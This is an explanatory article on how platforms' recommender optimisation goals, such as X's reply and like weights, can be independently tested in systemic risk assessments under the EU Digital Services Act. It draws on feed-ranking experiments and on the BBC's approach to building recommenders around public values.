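# Independent testing of platform optimisation goals in systemic risk assessment

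## What are optimisation goals, and what is a systemic risk assessment?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products people see on an online service. Such systems produce Facebook's feed, TikTok's For You page and Amazon's product suggestions. Each ranks items by a quantity the company has chosen, such as the likelihood of a click or the expected minutes of viewing. That quantity, including the weights that combine its parts, is the system's optimisation goal.

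The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, among other things. Each company writes its own assessment. The claim at issue is that nobody can rely on such an assessment unless independent researchers and auditors can test what the recommender system optimises and how that relates to public values, meaning the things a society wants to protect regardless of a platform's business interests.

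### From candidates to a feed

A large platform hosts far more material than anyone could look at, so its software narrows it down in stages. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre on free speech at Columbia University, compared the feeds of five major platforms and found that they all follow roughly the same sequence. The software picks a pool of candidates, scores each one, and assembles the feed from the scores.

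X, formerly Twitter, has released much of its code, so outsiders can follow in some detail how it selects and orders posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the 2025 version. Each time a user opens the For You timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest found by models of interests and past interactions. Other models then predict how the user will react to each candidate, and the software calculates a score from those predictions. Filters, some applied before scoring and some after, remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user has already seen or that look unsafe. Finally, the software orders the remaining posts and adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. X has since changed the code. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the code,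 the August 2026 version starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and displays 35.

Most of the sophistication is in the predictions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that a model estimates a user's reaction to a post from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The model learns from a huge record of past behaviour, with very little human input about what makes a good recommendation. It produces a separate probability for each kind of action, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a visit to the author's profile. The main model in X's 2025 code predicts 15 of these actions, and the August 2026 model predicts about sixty by JOPR's count.

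A weighted sum turns these probabilities into one number:

score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

The sum runs over all the actions. The probabilities differ for every pair of user and post, while the company sets the ranking weights. A weight can be negative, so that a high chance of the user blocking the author or reporting the post lowers the score. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, introduced in 2018, had the same form, with an adjustment for how close the user was to the person posting.

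An example with two actions, liking and replying, shows what the weights do. Suppose a like always has a weight of 1. The user is fairly likely to like post A but very unlikely to reply to it. They are less likely to like post B but more likely to reply to it. The probabilities are invented and higher than is typical. Narayanan reports that on most platforms, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1%.

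| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with reply weight 27 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.154 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.256 | 0.08 |

With a reply weight of 27, post A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154 and post B scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.008 = 0.256, so the user sees B first. With a reply weight of 5, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so the user sees A first, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a reply weight of 10, where both posts score 0.12.

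Real weights fall in this range. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in Twitter's 2023 release. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X put newer working weights online on 13 August 2026. In JOPR's reading of these, a reply counts 5 and a like 0.5, so a reply counts ten times as much.

People reply much less often than they like, so a reply needs a larger weight to affect the score at all. X gives this in its code as one reason for the differences between weights. A ratio of 27 therefore doesn't mean that the company thinks a reply is 27 times as valuable as a like. An action's effect on the score depends on its weight multiplied by its probability. At a weight of 27, replies supply 84% of B's score but only 35% of A's. Somebody who has the weights without the probabilities cannot tell which posts gain from them.

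The order also depends on multipliers that the 2025 code applies to the sum. By default, these include 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow and another 0.75 for replies. If post B were a reply from an account the user does not follow, its score would fall from 0.256 to 0.144, and post A would rank first again even with a reply weight of 27.

### Four meanings of "the goal"

People who argue about a feed's goal often mean different things by it. The broadest meaning is the company's business aim. Most social media companies depend on advertising, and how they sell it affects what they want from users. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, video services such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the view, whereas Facebook and X more commonly charge for an action, such as a click on a link or a purchase. These pricing models give video services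 a reason to keep people watching and Facebook a reason to keep them clicking.

An aim like that is of little use for ranking a single post. Narayanan points out that there is no good way to connect one ranking decision with advertising revenue or a user's long-term loyalty. Companies therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about.

Platforms need a metric to decide whether to launch a change to their ranking system. In an A/B test, engineers give the new version to a random sample of users, leave others on the old version and compare the two groups on that metric. The Knight Institute's researchers name session length, engagement and return visits per day among the outcomes for which companies tune their feeds. A launch metric of this kind describes a whole group of users over days or weeks, and it need not appear in the formula that scores a post.

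The prediction models have goals in a narrower sense. Engineers train each model, or each output of a larger model, to predict one thing accurately, such as whether a user will reply to a post. That accuracy does not depend on whether replies are desirable. A company that wanted fewer arguments on its service could use the same model and give predicted replies a negative weight. Some targets are closer to a judgement of quality. For example, YouTube combines a prediction of how long a person will watch a video with an estimate of how much they will value watching it.

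People set the ranking weights and often change them. Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter stored the weights apart from the rest of its code for this reason. The company had already updated the published file once by the time his article appeared. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread that goes through each code release, the X user Mick listed five successive values between August and December 2026 for the weight on a predicted "not interested" response, from −43.2 to −55.72.

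Suppose staff raise the reply weight from 5 to 27. Post B now outranks post A, although the business aim and the models have not changed. Whether the new weight lasts depends on the launch metric. If people in the test group come back more often, the company has a reason to keep it. The launch metric is therefore a better guide than the current weights to how the feed's weights will change. A company can also describe its goal truthfully at one level and leave the others unclear. Platforms commonly tell users that the feed shows what they will find interesting. They cannot measure interest directly for every post, so they use likes, comments or time spent as proxies, and users cannot tell from the description which proxy the company chose.

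A company may also want many things besides engagement from a ranking. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) sort the objectives behind recommendation design into sixteen categories. They write about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of the biggest platforms, rather than the DSA, but a platform's motives do not depend on which law applies. Their benchmark is independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. The other fifteen objectives may pull a ranking away from it.

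| Group | Objectives in Franck and Peitz's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Earning from third parties' transactions; selling the platform's own offers; extracting surplus from end users; sponsored recommendation; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on the platform's ecosystem; preserving the platform's position as a gateway |
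| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; the platform's integrity and safety |

Engagement and retention, which dominate public debate, are one kind of optimisation goal. Another is learning users' preferences, which can lead a system to show a video because the user's reaction will be informative, whether or not the user enjoys it. Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on this kind of exploration. Platforms also have benign goals, such as demoting scams or showing voting information.

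Goals are hard to test because one design choice can fit several of these objectives. Users and sellers often cannot tell whether prominent placement reflects relevance, payment, favouritism towards the platform's own products or some longer-term strategy. Franck and Peitz call this an inferential gap between design levers and the objectives behind them, and they also consider how regulators should intervene when the objectives remain uncertain. An outsider with access could check that replies have a weight of 27, but would need experiments or internal documents to support the inference that the company chose that weight to stop users from moving to a rival.

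### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them individually. It started in April 2023 with 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok, the Amazon Store and Google Search (Rijo, *Explaining systemic risk*, 2026). There are now 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The Commission designated the three newest on 31 August 2026, and its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives them until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT, which had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, counts as a search engine.

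Article 34 requires each of these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The Act contains no definition of "systemic risk". It has a list in four parts:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular human dignity, private and family life, the protection of personal data, freedom of expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
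- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being.

In the EU's AI Act, by contrast, "systemic risk" means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

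A company must assess foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. The depth of the assessment should match the severity and probability of each risk. Article 34 also lists five factors that the company must examine as possible influences on the risks. The first is the design of recommender systems, and the others are content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices. Rijo adds that the company must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example by networks of fake accounts, and take account of differences between regions and languages.

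A company must carry out its first assessment when these duties begin to apply to its service, and further assessments at least once a year. It must also carry out an assessment before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. It is unclear from the wording whether a new ranking weight could ever be such a functionality, and the company makes the first judgement. If it decides that a new weight does not qualify, a weight that takes five values in a few months can change many times between assessments.

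Article 35 then requires a company to mitigate the risks it has found with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The company must also consider how those measures affect fundamental rights, since removing too much lawful speech is itself a harm. The measures the article suggests include testing and adapting the recommender system. For instance, a company that traced a risk to its reply weight could lower the weight and measure the result.

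The company then hires and pays an outside firm to audit its compliance with the Act every year under Article 37. Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and a report on how it has acted on the audit. The company need not publish the supporting documents, but it must keep them for at least three years and give them to the Commission or the national regulator on request. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act, though the company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, likens to a settlement.

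Articles 37 and 40 give auditors and approved researchers some access to information behind the published text. But Article 34 does not require platforms to state the launch metric or the ranking weights, and an assessment can be complete without any outsider having checked them. *DSA Risk Assessment*, by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, calls recommender systems the "least assessable" structural component of systemic risk. DSA Observatory's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* proposes that platforms consistently disclose their input data and weights, which would not reveal the launch metric but would let independent experts compare what different services optimise and might improve the assessments.

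## Does the choice of goal change what people see and how it affects them?

Changing the weight given to replies can reverse the order of two posts, but this matters for a risk assessment only if people see a noticeably different feed, or feel, think or act differently as a result. Since 2020, several research teams have tested for such effects in experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X. The experiments leave little doubt that ranking changes what people see. The effects on feelings and opinions are small and do not appear in every study, and nobody has measured the effects on a society as a whole.

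Most of these experiments test goals only indirectly. A common design compares the platform's ranked feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts from followed accounts first and so has no optimisation goal. On X, the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison measures more than the effect of the scoring formula. Other teams have used a browser extension to rearrange posts the platform has already ranked, which adds a second goal on top of the platform's own.

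### What people see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, plus the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one. The chronological tweets reflect a user's own choice of whom to follow, so the difference between the two sets shows what the ranking added.

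Some differences in the table are in standard deviations (SD), which express a difference relative to how much the ratings usually vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

| Ranked tweets compared with the newest tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

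The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more often expressed hostility towards a political opponent, by 0.24 SD in each case. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the newest ones overall, but preferred the newest among political tweets. The engagement goal therefore conflicted with users' stated wishes mainly over politics. The participants were younger than Twitter's American users and more likely to be Democrats, and their own views may have influenced their ratings. However, ratings of the tweets' content by the language model GPT-4 were much the same.

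Milli and colleagues also tested a different goal on the same tweets. From the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, they built a feed of the ten that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's selection, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about their opponents. ("Significant" means larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.) When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a great deal without any extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

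This comparison is unusually direct because the candidate tweets stay the same and only the goal changes. But it is small, and about half of the twenty tweets came from Twitter's engagement ranking, so it cannot show what a platform would select for the same goal from millions of posts.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found large differences in content between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. Several hundred of their participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed, against 27% in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed had larger shares of posts from entertainment accounts (52% against 42%) and political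 activists (27% against 22%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), while the difference for liberal posts was smaller (33% against 32%).

It is hard to say how much of that conservative tilt comes from an engagement goal. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend partly on the platform owner's preferences. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes how the tilt could arise without political intent. In this account, Democrats on X often reply to posts that clash with their values, the system learns from the replies and shows them more such posts, and the feed drifts further from what these users care about. The study's data fit this explanation, but the researchers have not yet tested it experimentally. If they are right, the heavy weight X gives to replies is plausibly part of the cause.

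### The disputed Facebook result

The main contrary evidence comes from a large study conducted with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left others on the default ranking. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary of the study from George Washington University, reports that the chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. If engagement ranking promoted untrustworthy content, the chronological feed should have contained less of it. On Facebook, however, the chronological feed also contained less uncivil content and fewer slurs. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) adds that Facebook users saw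 more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the default ranking had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, partly to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset to track views of more than a thousand news sources over about a year. From election day on 3 November 2020 until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than otherwise.

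Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much of that gap could be due to the emergency measures. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was about 59. Undoing a 24% reduction from the emergency measures raises it to about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). On these figures, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%. The calculation is only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the emergency measures did not cover the whole experiment, and a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of their effect.

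Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a comparison with another ranking system might have produced different results. Their experiment is still informative about the weeks in which it ran, because it randomly assigned users to two groups that used Facebook at the same time. The criticism most weakens conclusions about Facebook's ranking in normal times, including those drawn from the findings on attitudes, because the group on the default ranking spent much of the study with a feed that Meta had deliberately made safer.

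The study's terms were generous by the standards of the field. Meta could refuse a research design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had final say over what they published, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a statement from CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics. But the academics did not control the ranking they used as a basis for comparison. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that scientists register their experiments in advance but platforms do not register even major changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew of a study could improve its feed for the duration of the study.

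### Feelings and opinions

Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* records that the 2020 team had expected a chronological feed to reduce polarisation over political issues. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes did not differ measurably from those of people on the default ranking. Related experiments on Meta's platforms cut reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources and political advertising, also without a detectable effect on polarisation.

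Gauthier and colleagues may have found part of the reason. Without help from X, they randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

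Switching the algorithmic feed off changed none of the political attitudes the researchers measured, as in the Meta study. Switching it on made people's opinions more conservative by 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41% compared with 33%).

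The accounts people follow could explain the asymmetry. Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's influence, because it shows posts from accounts that the algorithm may have led a person to follow over several years.

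The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who started on each feed. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves. They were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who prefer a chronological feed may also differ in ways that surveys don't measure. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

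Two other teams did change feelings towards the other party, by targeting particular kinds of post instead of replacing the whole feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the browser as the feeds loaded, in the summer of 2024. The work appeared in Science the following year (Stanford University, 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

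After three days without changes, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed for a week, and a parallel experiment added more of them. Each had its own control group. Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

- With 91% less exposure to flagged posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1).
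- With 23% more exposure, they felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8).

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But two separate experiments with opposite treatments gave opposite results of about the same size, as one would expect if the posts were the cause. Surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger of about five points on a 100-point scale. These changes had gone by the final survey, and Piccardi and colleagues did not measure warmth after that.

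It is less clear that an engagement goal promotes such posts. The researchers found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore make a feed more hostile simply by showing more political posts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest and longest of these experiments, tested feeds ranked for a social aim as well as the platform's own. It altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 election. Of the 9,386 people in the sample, a control group kept the platforms' own ranking and the rest got one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

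| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts that go against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
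| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. Polarisation was one of three outcomes that changed significantly, out of ten main outcomes the researchers had named in advance. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, and the polarisation result is significant at that threshold but not at a stricter one. But the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and their average is not far from what Piccardi and colleagues found with a different method, so this small effect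 is probably real.

Both teams compare their results with the long-term growth of affective polarisation in the United States. It has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a drop of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of growth. The arithmetic is correct, but the number of years depends as much on how slowly the average moves as on how strongly a feed affects people.

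Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those with the Add News or Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Add News was also one of the two best rankers for polarisation, so it is hard to judge whether a feed is better by a single measure.

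### What another goal costs in engagement

Stray and colleagues found that ranking for other goals reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 22 seconds a day, and on Reddit by less, but increased it on X by 19 seconds a day. These changes are small and cover only time in a desktop browser. Still, if a platform's ranking already maximises attention, any other goal should reduce it. The increase on X therefore suggests that its ranking was not the best possible one even for holding people's attention, and that at least some changes in the public interest need not cost a company anything.

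Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect would be small, but their figures make that conclusion less certain. People reshared 0.46% of posts when their feeds contained fewer flagged posts, against 0.74% in the control group. The experiment was too small to tell whether this drop of more than a third was due to chance. A platform could reasonably want better evidence before accepting that the change would not reduce engagement.

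### Effects on a whole society

The *Digital Services Act* requires companies to assess effects on elections, civic discourse and public health. Hardly any of the experiments measure effects on that scale. Researchers change the feed for a few hundred or a few thousand people and compare them with others on the same platform, so the comparison misses any effect the ranking has on everyone at once.

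The clearest effect is on the people who produce the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages. People who post learn which ones spread, and over time the supply of material changes for every reader. This can do serious damage even if results on short-term persuasion are weak or mixed.

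An example with invented numbers shows how an experiment can miss the effect of ranking on what people write. Suppose 10% of posts on a platform are angry. The company raises the weight its ranking gives to replies, and writers respond by getting angrier, until 15% of posts are angry. The new ranking also favours angry posts, so they fill 20% of the average feed. A researcher then gives a random group a chronological feed. That group sees 15% angry posts and everyone else sees 20%, so the researcher concludes that ranking adds five percentage points. The full increase from the original 10% is ten points. The experiment misses half of it because both groups read the same writers, who had already become angrier.

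Milli and colleagues name this as a limit of their own study, and they add that the ranking also influences whom people follow, which changes the chronological feed used as the baseline. In an experiment, someone who becomes less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, but most of that person's friends still have the old ranking. For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect that their rankers would reduce polarisation more if a platform applied them to everyone, and they cite earlier research that observed creators adapting to ranking. Their expectation is reasonable, but they did not measure this effect. Creators might equally learn to imitate whatever a new goal rewards, which would shrink the benefit.

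The recommender system can adapt as well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform that serves its average user about 400 videos a day. The intervention changed the ranking of at most one recommendation in 400, yet total use rose by about 2% during the week of the campaign and use at night by nearly 15%. Some of the increase in engagement lasted for several weeks. The researchers think this happened because the recommender system adapted to the intervention. They did not measure opinions. Still, the result bears directly on the duty to carry out a new assessment before a change with a "critical impact", because a company that judged this change by the share of recommendations it affected would have dismissed it as trivial.

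Some researchers have started to study groups instead of isolated individuals. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, from the University of Copenhagen, reports on the university's study with Dresden University of Technology and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Even minimal changes to how an algorithm sorted content affected how polarised groups became and how accurately they judged the facts. A group in a study still differs greatly from an electorate, where people also watch television, talk to their neighbours and use several platforms.

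Measuring the effect on a whole population would require changing the ranking for everyone in some regions but not others, and keeping the change in place long enough for writers as well as readers to adjust. Even that would miss part of the effect, because popular accounts have followers in both kinds of region and write the same posts for all of them.

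## Which public values should a goal be tested against, and who decides?

Anyone who tests a feed has to decide what to look for. Milli and colleagues looked for anger and hostility in tweets, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge set ten main outcomes in advance. Either study might have reached a different result for the same feeds with other outcomes. A company that assesses systemic risk faces this choice on a much larger scale. It cannot test a ranking formula against "civic discourse", one of the areas in Article 34, until somebody has defined what damage to civic discourse would look like in the data.

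### From a value to a measurement

Turning a value into a test takes five steps. Someone must name the value, describe a specific harm or benefit, identify the people it affects, choose a measure, and set the threshold at which the result counts for or against the goal.

Testers can miss a problem if they skip a step, such as naming the group at risk. Suppose 1% of a platform's users get feeds in which 5% of the videos concern self-harm, and nobody else sees any. The average across all users is 0.05%, which looks negligible. The tester would find the alarming 5% figure only by measuring that group separately.

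Setting the threshold is the hardest step. Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, compares platforms with factories that emit carbon dioxide. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions, study their effects and set a limit. There is no similar unit for measuring damage to public debate, and people disagree about what that damage consists of.

There is also disagreement about which values belong on the list. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), a group that included academics and staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, merged four earlier collections of values in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* and added some of their own. They then consulted about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of companies, universities and civil society groups. They discuss the resulting values under five themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public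 discourse, and safety. The list depends partly on whom they asked. For example, it includes civic engagement and environmental sustainability, although the people consulted did not consider them particularly relevant to online platforms.

Stray and colleagues list values instead of harms because a recommender has to rank content, and ruling out harms does not settle the order. A rule against promoting false stories, for example, does not determine which true stories a news recommender should put first. Article 34 of the DSA has the same limitation because it lists negative effects. A feed could score well on all of them and still be of little use to anyone.

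### A feed for someone in a crisis

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, propose breaking each broad risk into scenarios. A scenario states who is affected, what characterises them, what harm they suffer, which part of the platform is involved and what the wider effect on society might be. In their main example, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation of TikTok, the For You feed shows a young adult in a temporary personal crisis too many videos that describe or show self-harm. This might worsen the mental health crisis among young adults generally.

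They consider three ways of testing this:

- collecting TikTok's search results for terms related to self-harm for 30 days;
- running artificial accounts, known as sock puppets, that pose as people aged 18 to 25, scroll for an hour a day, pause on videos about depression and search for related topics;
- surveying 1,000 regular TikTok users.

Meßmer and Degeling rank such measures by how much of the scenario each can detect and how difficult it is to carry out. Search results show how much of this material exists, but not whether the feed promotes it. Artificial accounts show what the feed promotes, but not how it affects users emotionally. Users can report their feelings in a survey, but they can only guess at what the algorithm did. Meßmer and Degeling think that the search results and the survey together could be enough for this scenario. The two would not be enough to test the optimisation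 goal, because neither isolates the effect of the ranking.

The example below shows one possible test of the goal. Its results are invented, and so is its threshold, because Meßmer and Degeling leave open what level of exposure is "excessive".

| Step | In this case |
|---|---|
| Value | Mental well-being |
| Harm | Repeated exposure to videos that describe or show self-harm |
| Group | People aged 18 to 25 in a temporary personal crisis |
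| Measure | Share of such videos among all those the feed recommends during an hour's use a day for two weeks |
| Threshold | 2% |

The hypothesis is that ranking for viewing time pushes the share above 2% for accounts that behave like a person in a crisis. To test it, the researchers need two sets of identical accounts, one on the current ranking and one on a version that gives less weight to viewing time. If the share were 6% on the current ranking and 1.5% on the other version, the result would count against the goal, because changing the goal would bring exposure below the threshold. If the share were 6% in both sets, exposure would still be too high, but the weight on viewing time would not explain it. The cause might be how the software picks its candidates. Only the company can supply the second version, so outsiders can complete only half of this test on their own.

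The share of videos that concern self-harm is hard to measure accurately. Suppose that 5 videos in 1,000 actually do, and that the researchers' software finds all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995. It reports about 15 videos, or 1.5%, which is three times the true share. People can check the flagged videos, but they must decide whether a video about recovering from self-harm counts. Meßmer and Degeling warn that platforms can block videos meant to encourage people who live with mental illness. A platform that cut the measured share to zero might harm the group the test was meant to protect, so the test should also track how many people the recovery videos reach.

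### When the proxy misses the goal

A platform's description of its goal may not match what its software computes. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, traces this mismatch to the design of recommender systems, in which engineers have to turn a purpose, such as giving people what they like, into a task a computer can perform. Liking, needing and wanting are different things, and the computer has only proxies for them, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. In Hildebrandt's view, a better proxy can reduce the mismatch but not remove it, because a proxy is never identical to what it stands for.

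In the crisis scenario, someone who stops at a video about self-harm because it upsets them may add as much viewing time as someone enjoying a cookery video. The system can therefore do very well on its proxy, viewing time, but badly at the company's stated goal of showing people what interests them. An auditor who compares the stated goal with users' well-being is examining something the software never calculates.

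Hildebrandt also argues that commercial recommender systems partly create the preferences they are supposed to detect, because companies profit from steering people towards lucrative ones. If so, clicks on recommendations are weak evidence that a system serves its users' wishes. The argument is conceptual, and Hildebrandt does not estimate how far any platform's proxy departs from its purpose. But Milli and colleagues measured one such gap on Twitter, between the political tweets it selected and what users said they wanted.

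Public-value measures are also proxies and can fail in the same way. Hildebrandt cites the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose researchers track self-harm videos by their hashtags. If the platform bans those hashtags and users switch to new ones, the measured share falls while people keep seeing the same videos, a risk Meßmer and Degeling describe. Testers can guard against this by drawing fresh samples each time and not announcing their search terms, though this makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

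### The BBC's attempt

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has tried to build its recommender systems around public values from the start. Its Royal Charter requires it to act in the public interest and to inform, educate and entertain. By 2023 it had developed a procedure for editors, data scientists and product managers to work together on each system.

The editors list items likely to cause trouble, such as articles on political, legal or distressing subjects, and the data scientists run them through a prototype. The editors score the resulting recommendations on a purpose-built scale and add comments. The data scientists then adjust the model, or add rules that block unsuitable items, and repeat the test until the scores reach a threshold. The public gets the new system only after it has stayed above a quality threshold for several weeks in a row.

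This is a working test of a recommender against public values, and it relies on editors' judgement throughout. The BBC had not found a metric that captured those values well enough for software to optimise. Editors controlled what could be launched, but once a system was live, staff still judged its success by the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click on. If launch metrics shape a system over time, as they do on commercial platforms, the BBC's recommenders would tend to favour items that attract clicks, within the limits the editors set.

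The BBC also had an easier task than a social media company. It makes or commissions everything it recommends, so editors have already checked each item. It depends mainly on a licence fee. Its editors have a public mandate to judge what serves the audience, and nobody has a comparable mandate for TikTok or X.

### Who sets the standard?

Under the DSA, the company is the first to make most of the choices about which public values a goal is tested against. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, objects that these choices are political but the language of risk makes them look technical. For example, when people talk about the risk to children's mental health, some mean posts that promote narrow standards of beauty, others mean addictive design, and some politicians mean information about gay and transgender people. Each definition leads to a different test,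 and facts about the platform can't show which definition is correct.

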